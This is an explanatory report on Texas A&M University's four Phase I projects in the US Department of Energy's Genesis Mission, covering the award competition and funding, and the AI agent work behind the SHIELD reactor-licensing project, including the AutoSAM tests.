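# Texas A&amp;M University in the Genesis Mission

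## What the Genesis Mission is and what Texas A&M announced

On 27 July 2026 Texas A&M University, a public research university in College Station, Texas, announced that it had joined the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy (DOE) programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). Five days earlier DOE had named the programme's first 278 research projects. Texas A&M University (2026) listed four of these, each led by one of its researchers. Two use AI to find critical minerals or ways of recovering them. The third is about running delicate nuclear physics experiments, and the fourth is about the safety analysis and licensing of nuclear reactors.

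DOE is as much a science agency as an energy agency. It is the largest federal funder of basic research in the physical sciences. Its 17 national laboratories have supercomputers, particle accelerators, test reactors and other equipment that few universities could afford. Some of the laboratories work mainly on nuclear weapons, under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-independent part of DOE. The Texas A&M projects involve Argonne near Chicago, Lawrence Berkeley in California and Pacific Northwest in Washington State.

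### The mission and its aims

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The goal, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. Scientific productivity has no agreed unit, and papers, patents and discoveries per dollar can all change for reasons unrelated to productivity, so the goal is better read as an ambition than as a target that anyone could check in 2035.

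Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science and a former head of research at IBM, directs the mission. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil rejects accounts that the office is diverting other research money to the mission. The dispute matters to universities because many of their scientists also depend on DOE's ordinary grants.

The mission's research is divided into energy dominance (the administration's phrase for plentiful domestic energy), discovery science and national security. Texas A&M's announcement calls these the "three major pillars", but DOE's first-anniversary fact sheet uses "pillars" for the mission's list of scientific challenges, its computing platform and its workforce training.

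In February 2026, the Department of Energy (DOE) published the first 26 of its National Science and Technology Challenges, problems on which it thinks AI could make an unusual difference. FedScoop reported that the list has since grown to 33, partly through new entries and partly through subdivisions of old ones. Twenty federal agencies now take part. DOE's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes each of the original challenges in about a page, covering the problem, how AI might solve it, why DOE is well placed to try, and what the country would gain. These challenges range from the electric grid and nuclear waste cleanup to quantum algorithms and nuclear threat detection.

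Three of the 26 bear directly on the Texas A&M projects:

- **Critical minerals.** Domestic production is expensive and slow, partly because so many steps lie between identifying a source and refining a usable product. DOE wants AI to join geophysical data, process design, cost estimates and economic models in one connected system.
- **Nuclear energy.** DOE wants AI to help design, license, build and run reactors, with people reviewing the work. It hopes to at least halve schedules and to cut operating costs by more than 50%.
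- **Particle accelerators.** These machines need constant human adjustment. DOE's proposed remedy includes digital twins, which are computer models of a particular machine that take in the machine's own data and so stay current. A twin that simulated the whole beam in real time could greatly shorten the hours that staff spend on tuning.

Only the nuclear entry puts numbers on its goals, and those are goals for a national effort. No single project answers for them.

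### The platform

The mission also involves building a large piece of infrastructure, which DOE calls the American Science and Security Platform. Myshatyn (2026), in *Genesis Mission*, describes it as the mission's central mechanism. According to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), the platform is meant to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. If the platform works, a geochemist could use it to train a model on one laboratory's measurements, run it on a second laboratory's supercomputer and test the prediction with an instrument at a third, all in one place and without a separate arrangement for each step.

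Teams from the national laboratories divide the work. According to the Department of Energy, one prepares the scientific data, another links the computers and research facilities, and a third works on AI models that can form hypotheses, run simulations and carry out experiments. Two more handle the national challenges and the partnerships with industry and universities.

Much of this relies on language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models can answer questions, write computer code and summarise documents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a series of steps, calls other software to carry them out, and acts on the results. For instance, an agent working on a reactor might set up a simulation, detect that it crashed, correct the input file and run it again. "Agentic" in a project's title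 means the project uses such agents.

It is less clear how much of the platform exists. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reported that the department planned to unveil a minimum viable product, a first version with only basic functions, before the end of 2026. In July DOE promised the selected teams access to agent software, commercial AI models and supercomputer time. By November it had switched on Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Preparing the data is harder than supplying computers and software licences, because decades of laboratory data are stored in different formats under different access rules, and somebody has to reconcile these before an AI system can use the data together.

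The Department of Energy (DOE) wrote of "AI" in July but had switched to "Super Intelligence", or SI, by October. The change could mislead readers new to the subject, because elsewhere the term usually means a system that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task. In *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), it covers much more specific research tools, such as models that learn from RNA structures and software that designs microchips for extreme environments.

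### The four projects

Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects in the July selection, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). National laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4. EnergyCapitalHTX counted twelve Texas-based projects in the selection. If it counted by lead institution, Texas A&M leads a third of them.

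| Leader | College or agency | Project | Main laboratory partner | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Hui Chu | Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station (TEES) | AI-Guided Map for Biomining of Critical Minerals (AIM-BioCM) | Lawrence Berkeley | Critical minerals |
| Jonas Karthein | College of Arts and Sciences | Scalable Agentic Digital Twins for Autonomous Precision Facilities | Argonne | Particle accelerators |
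| Yang Liu | TEES | SHIELD: Secure Human-in-the-loop Intelligence (for the safety analysis and licensing of reactors) | Argonne | Nuclear energy |
| Nicholas Perez | College of Arts and Sciences | Multimodal AI Finders for REE Deposits (in Texas, Colorado and the wider Southwest) | Pacific Northwest | Critical minerals |

The university itself links Chu, Perez and Karthein to their challenges. It places Liu's project only under energy dominance, but SHIELD's aims closely match the nuclear energy challenge.

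In these titles, "critical minerals" are minerals that the US government considers essential to the economy or national security and whose supply is at risk of disruption. The category is partly political, since a mineral can become critical because a foreign supplier becomes unreliable. Biomining is the use of microbes to extract metals from rock or waste. A "multimodal" model combines several kinds of data, such as satellite images and chemical analyses. A "human-in-the-loop" system must wait at set points for a person to review or approve its work.

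REE stands for rare earth elements, a group of 17 metals: the 15 lanthanides plus scandium and yttrium. Manufacturers use them in strong permanent magnets, electronics and weapons. Most are not especially rare in the Earth's crust, but they seldom occur in concentrations worth mining. They are also chemically similar, so they tend to occur together and are hard to separate. Perez's team has taken on the problem of finding the unusual places where geological processes have concentrated them.

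Each of the four teams includes a national laboratory, which the Department of Energy's rules encouraged. Its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) told applicants for the smaller awards to combine at least two of three kinds of institution: national laboratories or their user facilities, companies, and universities or nonprofits. A team of one university and one laboratory met this requirement.

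### Why two projects belong to TEES

Chu is a professor of civil and environmental engineering at Texas A&M University, and Liu is an assistant professor of nuclear engineering there. Their projects are listed under TEES, an engineering research agency of the State of Texas. Both TEES and the university belong to the Texas A&M University System, a group of public universities and state agencies. The university's engineers commonly run their outside research grants through TEES, which administers the money.

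Karthein is a physicist and Perez is a geologist, and the announcement lists their projects under the College of Arts and Sciences, which includes their departments. So the projects are divided by their leaders' disciplines, and two projects on the same minerals challenge are in different parts of the Texas A&M system.

The arrangement may also have had a practical advantage. DOE divided its call for proposals into narrow subjects called focus areas and allowed an institution to lead only one application in each. It generally treated bodies with separate federal registrations as separate institutions, so if TEES and the university were registered separately, each could have led an application in the same focus area.

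### What "joined" means

In July, DOE selected four applications from Texas A&M, each with a named principal investigator, the researcher who leads the project and answers for it. Saying that the university "joined" a national mission suggests that it signed up as a whole institution, perhaps with duties and a say in the mission's decisions. Other universities described the same event more plainly. The University of Texas at Austin's *Department of Energy’s New AI-for-Science ‘Genesis Mission’ Awards Funding* reports that five of the university's teams won funding, two as leaders and three as partners. Texas A&M leads more projects than UT Austin but has the same kind of relationship with DOE.

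Even "won funding" was slightly premature. DOE said in July that selection began negotiations but did not commit the department to pay, and that it could withdraw a selection during those negotiations.

Federal agencies that have joined the mission can help decide what it works on by introducing their own challenges. NASA, for example, introduced challenges on space superiority and on using its seven decades of science and engineering. A university with an award instead works on a problem that DOE has already chosen, though its researchers propose the method.

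A university could also, in principle, join the Genesis Mission Consortium, which DOE established in February 2026. RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, operates it for DOE. Its working groups cover subjects such as data standards, robotics and the testing of AI models. Members intend to contribute computing power, technical expertise, other in-kind support, or AI tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their language models. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported in October that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia.

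DOE tells applicants that a research award neither confers membership in the Consortium nor requires it. On 22 July, the Department of Energy (2026) gave the membership as the 17 national laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 industrial, nonprofit and philanthropic organisations. That breakdown has no category for universities, and DOE added that it was only then expanding its engagement with academic institutions. It had already discussed their part in the mission at a separate summit for university and philanthropic leaders, which Agarwal described in *Research Universities, DOE Kick Off Partnership to Accelerate Science Through AI*.

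Texas A&M's announcement, made five days after that count, does not mention the Consortium. The university was therefore most probably not a member when it said it had joined the mission. It may have joined the Consortium since, but the four awards are not evidence either way, and the projects do not depend on membership.

Texas A&M's president, Susan Ballabina, said the university's role "underscores the caliber of our research enterprise" and looked forward to collaboration on a larger scale. Angela Wilson, the vice president for research, said the role appeals to researchers because it gives them access to data, computing power and expertise that they could not otherwise bring together. Neither described a task for the university as an institution beyond the work of its researchers.

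## How the awards were won, what they pay and how they are judged

Texas A&M's four projects were chosen in a single national competition, which the Department of Energy (DOE) opened on 17 March 2026. DOE set the rules in a Request for Applications (RFA) and expected to have $293.76 million to spend. DOE said this money came from current and earlier budget years, and that any later funding depends on Congress. The four awards are short trials for much larger awards, which would be paid for mostly from those later budgets.

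### The competition

The RFA had 21 topics, of which 17 came from the national challenges and four covered needs shared by the whole mission. The focus areas within a topic were quite specific. Under manufacturing, for example, one was about AI agents for chemical production and another was about processing materials. A small team had to pick one focus area. An institution could lead only one application per focus area but could be a partner in any number of others. A researcher could lead only one application in the whole competition.

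These limits matter for Texas A&M because it leads two projects on critical minerals. The Department of Energy's Biological and Environmental Research programme (BER), which selected 58 of the July projects, listed Chu's under "Geological Finders/Keepers", although there was another focus area for biological routes to critical minerals. Perez's project is not among BER's critical minerals selections, but the word "Finders" in its title suggests that the team applied in the same focus area and that a different DOE office selected the project. If so, the limit would have ruled out one of the two projects unless DOE counted TEES and the university as separate institutions.

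MIT (2026) posted an AI-generated summary of DOE's March webinar for applicants. According to the summary, reviewers would include both AI specialists and experts in the relevant science. They would weigh the innovation in a proposal, the potential gain from AI, the fit with the DOE office's mission, and the strength of the team and its plan. Applicants could use AI themselves but had to disclose any use beyond editing, and DOE warned that submitting an AI-written project description could amount to research misconduct.

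The University of Texas at Austin said DOE received more than 5,000 applications. DOE selected 278, a success rate of less than 5.6%. The rate for teams may have been higher, because one team could account for several applications. DOE discouraged but accepted "collaborative" applications, in which each institution on a team files its own. The count may also include applications for larger awards that DOE did not announce until October. Texas A&M's success rate is unknown because it named only its winners.

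### Phase I and the test of AI advantage

DOE offered two sizes of award:

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Nine months | Three years |
| Total for the whole team | $500,000 to $750,000 | About $6 million to $15 million |
| Required partners | At least two of three kinds: laboratory or user facility; company; university or nonprofit | At least one laboratory or user facility and one company |
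| Purpose | To test whether an AI workflow deserves a larger investment | To develop the approach with a larger team |

All four Texas A&M awards are Phase I. All but one of the first winners would receive Phase I funding, according to a *Science* report quoted in Agarwal's *Many AAU Institutions Among DOE's First Genesis Awards for AI Driven Science*. The exception was Prometheus, a $60 million reactor project led by Idaho National Laboratory, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026).

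In its guidance, DOE calculated the Phase II range of $6 million to $15 million from the size of Phase I awards. It wanted Phase II projects to involve three to five times as much effort per year as Phase I projects. A Phase I award of $500,000 over nine months is equivalent to about $667,000 a year, and three times that for three years is $6 million. An award of $750,000 over nine months is equivalent to $1 million a year, and five times that for three years is $15 million. DOE left out "per year" in most places in the original RFA, so readers could have expected a total of only $1.5 million to $3.75 million. It corrected the wording on 10 April, although the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission* (2026) had given the larger range from the start.

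A Phase I team has to design a research workflow that includes AI, demonstrate it, and measure what the AI adds, which DOE calls "AI advantage". In the RFA, DOE suggested several ways to show this. A team might make better predictions from well-prepared data, speed up an experiment through automation, or connect data and experiments more closely to check hypotheses sooner. The team might also show how performance improves with more data or computing power. Gil emphasised this last kind of evidence when describing Phase I, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications*. If a model's errors shrink predictably as the data grow, DOE can estimate what a bigger project would achieve before paying for it.

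Teams may also propose their own measures, and the RFA's description of Phase I sets no minimum gain. Some flexibility is unavoidable because a reactor safety analysis and a mineral map can't be measured in the same unit. But each team can then choose the measure on which it expects to do well, and DOE has to compare, for example, hours saved in an engineering office with the accuracy of a geological prediction.

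Liu's team expects SHIELD to cut time spent on repetitive tasks by at least 50% and total time for safety analysis and licensing work by roughly 30%, according to the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science's *Data science lab receives Genesis Mission grant award from Department of Energy* (2026). For halving the repetitive work to save 30% overall, that work must take up about 60% of the total now. To demonstrate these savings, the team would need a baseline from timing engineers who work without SHIELD, and it would also have to show that the faster analyses are just as good.

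### The go/no-go review

DOE holds a go/no-go review six months into a Phase I award to decide whether the team may compete for Phase II. A team can ask to postpone the review by up to three months if it needs to finish planned work, such as an experiment. This could help Karthein, who depends on scarce accelerator time.

Passing the review makes a team eligible to apply for Phase II but does not bring any money. DOE has warned that it may have no funds for a given focus area in 2027. Projects end if they do not win a Phase II award. DOE expects only "a small fraction" of Phase I teams to win one and has not given a number. If the fraction were one in ten, and the four Texas A&M projects had average and independent chances, the probability that none of them reached Phase II would be about two-thirds.

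A project that continues may have a quite different team, because DOE allows a Phase II team to merge several Phase I teams, drop members or bring in outsiders. Chu's project is one of eight that BER listed under "Geological Finders/Keepers", and some of the others overlap with it. For instance, David Costello of Kent State University leads a project to map sources of critical minerals across the continent. Its partners include Lawrence Berkeley and a US Geological Survey science centre, and Chu's team also includes both organisations. DOE could reasonably prefer one combined proposal to two separate ones, and Texas A&M might then continue as a partner but lose the lead.

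The rule on companies could also be an obstacle. Liu's team plans to test SHIELD with two nuclear companies, Oklo and Westinghouse, so it already has industrial partners. BER lists five partners for Chu, none of them a company, and the university named no company in its descriptions of Karthein's and Perez's projects. Unless they have company partners that the university did not mention, these three teams would each have to recruit a company before applying for Phase II.

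### What the four awards pay

The university did not publish the amounts of its awards, though some other winners did. Dallas Innovates' *UTA Lands DOE Genesis Mission Award to Keep AI Honest*, for example, put the University of Texas at Arlington's award at $750,000, the top of the Phase I range.

Within that range, four Phase I awards to Texas A&M would total an estimated $2 million to $3 million, or about 0.7% to 1% of the $293.76 million. The projects make up a larger share of the July selection by number, at 1.4%.

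The university will receive less than this. The Department of Energy (DOE) set the amounts for whole teams, and they include indirect costs, which are an institution's charges for overheads such as buildings and administration. DOE also pays national laboratories directly, so Argonne's share of Liu's project does not have to pass through TEES. Chu's team has six institutions: TEES, Lawrence Berkeley, the US Geological Survey, Emory University, Montana State University and the University of Montana. An even split would give each between $83,000 and $125,000. The real split is probably uneven, since the leader usually does more of the work and DOE allows unpaid partners, but the amount for each group is still small. It might pay for a few researchers for nine months and some laboratory work.

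Companies can also receive funding. DOE envisaged up to 20% of a project's budget going to all its companies combined. A company that takes federal money for research must cover at least 20% of its own project costs.

### Dates and contracts

DOE told Phase I applicants to budget for the period from 1 July 2026 to 31 March 2027, but it announced the selections on 22 July, after the planned start. Even an award that began that day would not reach its six-month review until 22 January 2027.

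The listed deadline for Phase I teams to apply for Phase II is 17 December 2026, about five weeks before that. DOE amended the RFA on 10, 17 and 20 April, and the last amendment moved the Phase I application deadline from 28 April to 1 May. In late August, DOE's entry on the federal grants website still listed 17 December as the closing date and showed no amendment after 20 April.

DOE may want to have the applications when it conducts the reviews, since the RFA describes a Phase II proposal from a Phase I leader as "part of the FY27 go/no-go decision process". If the deadline doesn't change, the Texas A&M teams will have to apply for millions of dollars based on less than five months of work. But DOE planned to amend the RFA or issue a new call in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, and could use either to set a later deadline. The RFA stays open after the deadline, though DOE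 can reject late applications without reviewing them.

All of this assumes that the negotiations with DOE have since produced signed awards. Georgia Tech (2026) noted in its announcement that awards also depend on available funding, but Texas A&M's announcement has no such note. In early August the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science described Liu's project as a grant award without mentioning a signed agreement, and BER's list from the same month still described its projects as selected for negotiation. The four teams may well have signed since then, but none of these statements confirms it.

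The contracts are "other transaction" agreements, which are more flexible than ordinary federal grants. DOE either reimburses a team's costs or pays when the team reaches agreed milestones. Each team must also agree a plan for managing and sharing its data. DOE expects teams to put data and models on the mission's platform where practical, with descriptions that let other authorised users find and reuse them. It also expects teams to take part in coordination across the mission. Preparing data for others to use could be a noticeable part of the work for a team with nine months and a small budget.

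### Comparison with other universities

Texas A&M did well by the number of projects it leads, with twice as many as UT Austin and one more than Carnegie Mellon University. The 142 universities that took part lead 168 projects in the July selection, an average of about 1.2 each. Agarwal reports that Stony Brook University "secured" six awards and Northwestern University four, but these totals may include projects that other institutions lead, so they are harder to compare with Texas A&M's.

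Texas A&M researchers may also be partners in projects led by other institutions, which the university's announcement does not cover. BER's list names the partners in 50 projects on biotechnology, water prediction and critical minerals. Texas A&M appears on it only once, through TEES, which leads Chu's project. Those 50 projects are less than a fifth of the July selection, so Texas A&M could still be a partner in other fields.

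However, the number of projects is a poor guide to how much money a university receives. On 8 October, the Department of Energy (DOE) announced six more Phase I awards and 12 Phase II awards. The Phase II awards total $159 million, an average of $13.25 million each. That average is more than four times the highest estimate for all of Texas A&M's projects combined. MIT, Harvard and the University of California San Diego each lead one of the Phase II projects. DOE's descriptions of these projects name their leaders but not their partners, so they do not show whether Texas A&M has a smaller role in any of them.

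These 12 teams applied directly for Phase II, which DOE allowed if they thought they had already met the aims of Phase I. No team has yet moved from Phase I to Phase II.

Two of the October projects are close to Texas A&M's subjects. Lawrence Berkeley leads one to build a shared system for running and designing particle accelerators, and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign leads another on extracting rare earth elements. Both projects could become partners for the Texas A&M teams, but they could also weaken the case for further large awards in the same fields, since DOE has already committed three years of funding to them.

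DOE now counts 297 projects in the first year, one more than the sum of its July and October announcements. At the published rates, the Phase I awards would cost $142 million to $212 million, and the Phase II awards, including Prometheus, would cost $219 million. The total of roughly $360 million to $430 million is well above the $293.76 million available. If DOE spreads the Phase II payments evenly over three years, the first year would cost $215 million to $285 million, which is within the available funding. This is only an estimate, but it suggests that DOE has already committed to large payments from future budgets before any Phase I team asks for more money.

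### The dispute over diverted funds

Some scientists complain that DOE is paying for the mission with money that would otherwise have gone to ordinary research. In a company blog post from April, Almeida (2026) wrote that nuclear physicists at the national laboratories learned in March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third in the 2026 fiscal year. Congress had rejected a 7% cut to DOE's Office of Science and kept its funding fairly steady. According to Almeida, DOE itself cut the nuclear physics budgets by moving money to Genesis.

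A company blog is weak evidence for a figure as large as a third. But the complaint is not confined to the blog, since Gil rejected it in the November interview with Zhang. Gil has also spent months asking Congress for more Genesis money, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). New money would ease future competition between Genesis and other research, but it would not explain where the 2026 money came from.

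DOE's documents fit either account. The $293.76 million came from existing budgets, and individual DOE offices paid for the topics. In April, DOE removed two offices from some topics because they had no money in the competition. Whether the money was diverted depends on what the offices that paid would otherwise have done with it. If Congress gave it to them for AI research, ordinary grants lost nothing. If they would have spent it on their usual programmes, the critics are right, even if every dollar still went to science.

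At Texas A&M, the dispute matters most to Karthein, who works in nuclear physics. If Almeida's account is correct, the mission has taken money from that field and returned some of it as short awards to a few teams. A nine-month award is a poor replacement for a longer grant, because a doctoral student needs several years of support.

The Phase II competition may also come at a difficult time. On the day DOE announced the July selections, Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, the year DOE would decide whether to continue any of the four projects.

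## AI for reactor safety analysis and licensing

Before a company can build a nuclear power reactor in the United States, it has to persuade the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency, that the design is safe. Much of the company's case consists of simulations of what would happen to temperatures, pressures and metal parts if, say, a coolant pump failed. Engineers explain the results in a licence application that can run to thousands of pages. Yang Liu's project, SHIELD, aims to automate the routine parts of this work. Shuiwang Ji, a computer scientist at Texas A&M, is its co-principal investigator, and the team works with Argonne National Laboratory.

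Much of that routine work is copying. According to the Texas A&M Institute of Data Science, engineers move information by hand between design tools, safety analysis codes (simulation programs) and licensing documents, checking formats and reconciling results at each step. If a designer changes the diameter of a pipe, someone may have to enter the new number in a thermal model, a stress model and several chapters of the application. If they miss one, the application becomes inconsistent, and the NRC may ask for more information, which adds time.

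In a set of Argonne slides, *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) contrasts the seven years and $500 million that the small-reactor developer NuScale needed for licensing with the 18-month target set by a new executive order. Dave's team also analysed more than 1,200 documents from the files of advanced reactor applications and found that 95% of the interactions between the NRC and applicants involved no issue that blocked progress. This suggests that most of the interactions are routine paperwork, which software might well speed up. But the figure is a share of interactions, not of time, so the other 5% could still account for much of the delay.

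### The planned workflow

SHIELD would connect the separate steps in one process. For a typical safety analysis, the software would:

1. retrieve the relevant technical references;
2. prepare a simulation and run it;
3. diagnose any errors;
4. assemble the results into a report for engineers to review.

The system would log every action so that a reviewer could trace each result to its origin. Engineers would have to approve every "consequential" step. If that includes every number, they may save little time, but if it includes only the finished report, they could easily miss a mistake the software made early in the analysis.

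For the retrieval step, Liu's group has generally used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model isn't a reliable source of details about a particular reactor, and it may "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false details. RAG reduces this risk by giving the model relevant text. Software splits manuals and reports into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the model's instructions. The model can then answer from those passages and cite the pages. This makes an answer easier to check, but it can still be wrong, because the search may miss the right passage or the model may use it incorrectly.

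### Why companies need their own copies of the models

Ji leads the work of adapting open-source AI models so that companies can run SHIELD on their own systems. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. Users of a closed model normally send their questions to computers that the developer or a cloud company controls.

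Reactor designs are valuable trade secrets, and some nuclear data and software are also subject to export controls. Zavier Ndum Ndum, who completed a doctorate under Liu in 2026, told Texas A&M Engineering that engineers can't simply give such information to a public chatbot. Storing the documents on a company's own computers doesn't fully protect them, because RAG software adds the passages it retrieves to the question, and if the model runs elsewhere, those passages are sent outside the company. A company can negotiate a secure connection to a commercial model, but if its rules forbid sending the data out at all, it has to run the model itself.

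That may mean using a weaker model. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested an open model small enough to run on one workstation. The test used 14 past papers from a basic reactor science exam that the NRC used to set for future reactor operators. The pass mark was 80%. The unmodified model answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the papers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on 3,577 worked examples. It passed no papers with retrieval alone, but with both retrieval and fine-tuning it averaged just under 80% and passed eight.

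This is relevant to SHIELD because Ndum built his tools without retraining any models. He wrote instructions for existing ones, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and connected them to documents and software. An open model might need more preparation to do the same work and might make different mistakes, so the team can't assume that one model's results will hold for another. But a reactor physics exam is a fairly indirect test of whether a model can set up a safety analysis, and larger open models may need less help.

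### The tests at Oklo and Westinghouse

The team will first try SHIELD on two kinds of analysis. It will test SHIELD on safety analysis with Oklo, which is developing sodium-cooled fast reactors. These reactors use liquid sodium to carry heat away from the core. Sodium stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, but it reacts violently with water and burns in air. The reactors are called fast because they don't slow down neutrons as ordinary reactors do.

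The test at Westinghouse, an established reactor manufacturer, will be on thermal-structural analysis, which calculates how heat makes parts expand and whether the resulting stresses could damage them. Texas A&M University says the team will demonstrate SHIELD on a sodium-cooled design and on the large light-water plants that companies are building today. The Westinghouse test presumably covers the light-water plants, which use ordinary water as their coolant.

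The pair is a good test of whether SHIELD is useful beyond one type of reactor. Sodium-cooled designs have few standard templates, so engineers often have to piece together a model from scattered and preliminary documents. Large light-water reactors have decades of established practice. AI may therefore help more with the Oklo analysis, but SHIELD's output will be easier to check at Westinghouse, where there should be more past analyses to compare it with.

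Liu's group is better prepared for Oklo because it has already worked on sodium-cooled systems. Oklo is also a partner in a separate $1 million project under Liu that uses machine learning to speed up long simulations (Liu, 2026, *SMART Lab Selected for Three Major DOE Research Projects*). SHIELD mainly covers the work before and after a simulation, so an engineer could benefit from both projects.

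### AutoSAM

The university's descriptions of SHIELD contain plans and forecasts but no results. The closest evidence comes from AutoSAM, an earlier system from Liu's group and Argonne. *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that writes input files for the System Analysis Module (SAM), a code Argonne developed for reactors that use coolants other than ordinary water. The NRC uses SAM in licensing.

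SAM represents a reactor as a network of parts such as pipes, pumps and heat exchangers. It solves equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy along each part. The model is one-dimensional, so it calculates how the temperature changes along a pipe but not across it. Engineers describe the network in an input file, which has separate blocks for the parts, their materials, the coolant's properties and the calculation settings. Errors in this file can make a reactor look safer than it is.

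SAM is closed-source, so language models have probably seen very little of its syntax in training. AutoSAM makes up for this with standing instructions about SAM, RAG over SAM's user guide and theory manual, and seven tools:

- **Two file readers**, one for spreadsheets and one for text files, which return the whole contents.
- **Two retrieval tools**, one for PDFs and one for images. The PDF tool converts pages into text, including equations and tables, and uses a separate vision model to describe the figures.
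- **Two instruction tools**, one for writing the SAM input file and one for checking it. The checker also applies fixed rules, for example to find missing blocks.
- **A Python tool**, which lets the agent run short programs.

AutoSAM processes PDFs and images in two stages. The agent first collects the information in an intermediate file that lists the values and their sources. The file is in YAML, a plain text format that is fairly easy to read, so an engineer can check it, correct a pipe length or add something missing from the documents. The agent then combines it with any spreadsheets and writes the input file for SAM.

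This is sensible because a person can check a list of values much more easily than a long file of specialised code. But after this check, in the second stage, the agent follows instructions to infer any missing blocks, boundary conditions and solver settings, so the final file can contain values that the engineer never saw in the intermediate one. AutoSAM labels its assumptions, which helps, but a careful engineer would still have to review the final file.

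### What AutoSAM did in its four tests

Abulawi and colleagues chose four cases of increasing difficulty, none of which the agent had seen before.

Liquid sodium flowed through a single vertical pipe, one metre long, with an insulated wall. Since no heat could enter or leave, the temperature should have stayed the same along the pipe, and it did. The agent had all the data in a spreadsheet and used all 30 values.

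The simulation modeled a fuel channel in which coolant flowed past solid nuclear fuel and the coolant's inlet temperature rose by 100 degrees over ten seconds. The fuel had negative temperature feedback, meaning the nuclear reaction should weaken as the fuel heats up. The simulation showed this weakening, and the agent used all 49 values from the spreadsheet.

The Advanced Burner Test Reactor is a conceptual sodium-cooled reactor. To model its core, the agent had to work out the layout from an image and find other details in a PDF. The model split the sodium into five parallel channels, added 250 megawatts of heat and joined the channels again. Temperatures and pressures in the model followed the expected patterns.

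The Molten Salt Reactor Experiment ran at Oak Ridge in the 1960s, with liquid salt as its coolant. The agent had to reconstruct the reactor's main loop, a closed loop that included the core, a pump and a heat exchanger. The documents lacked some information, so the researchers supplied additional data, such as the dimensions of parts. In the reconstruction, the salt heated up in the core and cooled in the heat exchanger, as it should.

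Across the two real reactor designs, the agent recovered 45 of the 51 items it needed from PDF text (about 88%) and all 37 it needed from images, including some lengths and positions that it had to work out. The results are encouraging for a difficult task, but the samples are small. If the 37 image items were independent, an agent that got 8% of such items wrong would still get them all right about one time in twenty.

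The simulations ran despite the six missing items. If anything, this makes the gaps more worrying, because an engineer will notice an input file that crashes, but one with a wrong or invented value may run and produce a believable answer. The researchers present the figures as a description of how information moves through the system, not as a formal test of its quality.

The tests also do not show how accurate the finished models are. The researchers compared the simulations with general expectations, such as that the hottest point in the salt loop should be near the core outlet. A model with a slightly wrong pipe diameter or heat transfer rate could satisfy the same expectation. A stronger test would compare each result with an expert's model of the same system, or with measurements where these exist. The researchers list a comparison of AutoSAM with human analysts as future work.

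They also tested AutoSAM only with SAM. They designed it to be adaptable, but each new code would need its own instructions and checks. The Westinghouse test will probably need many of these, because SAM calculates how fluids and heat move, while a thermal-structural analysis must also calculate stresses in solid parts. Models with hundreds of components may contain more information than the language model can handle at once.

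Finally, AutoSAM's users did some of the work that SHIELD would automate. They ran the simulations, reported errors to the agent and analysed the results. The agent could help with problems that users reported. In the Advanced Burner Test Reactor case, a user noticed that the pressure was too high, and the agent traced this to an incorrect pressure-loss value and corrected the input. The team has since built an error-resolution tool and a database of errors, and has been working on running simulations automatically.

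### AutoFLUKA and RADIANT-LLM

Two of Ndum's other systems cover parts of the SHIELD workflow that AutoSAM did not. *AutoFLUKA* (Ndum, Tao and colleagues, 2024) automates the use of FLUKA, a code that simulates how radiation travels by following many particles along random paths. It prepares the input, runs the simulation and processes the output, so it covers the whole sequence for at least one code. Ndum chose FLUKA partly because he did not have access to MCNP, a more common nuclear code whose distribution the government restricts.

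RADIANT-LLM is a research assistant for nuclear documents. Texas A&M Engineering reports that it searches files on a user's own computer and cites its sources by name and page number. Liu said that it does the reading and retrieving and "you just need to verify". It could help with SHIELD's first step, finding references, and with tracing claims in a finished report.

Early attempts outside the group, without such tools, were less successful. In May 2025, researchers at Oak Ridge spent a day trying general AI models on 14 problems in nuclear energy. Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* that teams using restricted codes could not get functional input files, even after a lot of prompting. Those models are now old, and a one-day workshop is a limited test, but the result supports the basic idea behind AutoSAM,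 which is to give the model the manuals it lacks.

Liu's group has built versions of most of the steps in SHIELD, but in separate systems and for different codes. Once the steps are combined, an error in one can carry over into the next. If each of four steps worked correctly 95% of the time and nobody caught any mistakes in between, the whole sequence would work only about 81% of the time. This is a good reason to have engineers approve the steps along the way.

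### Does the time saving add up?

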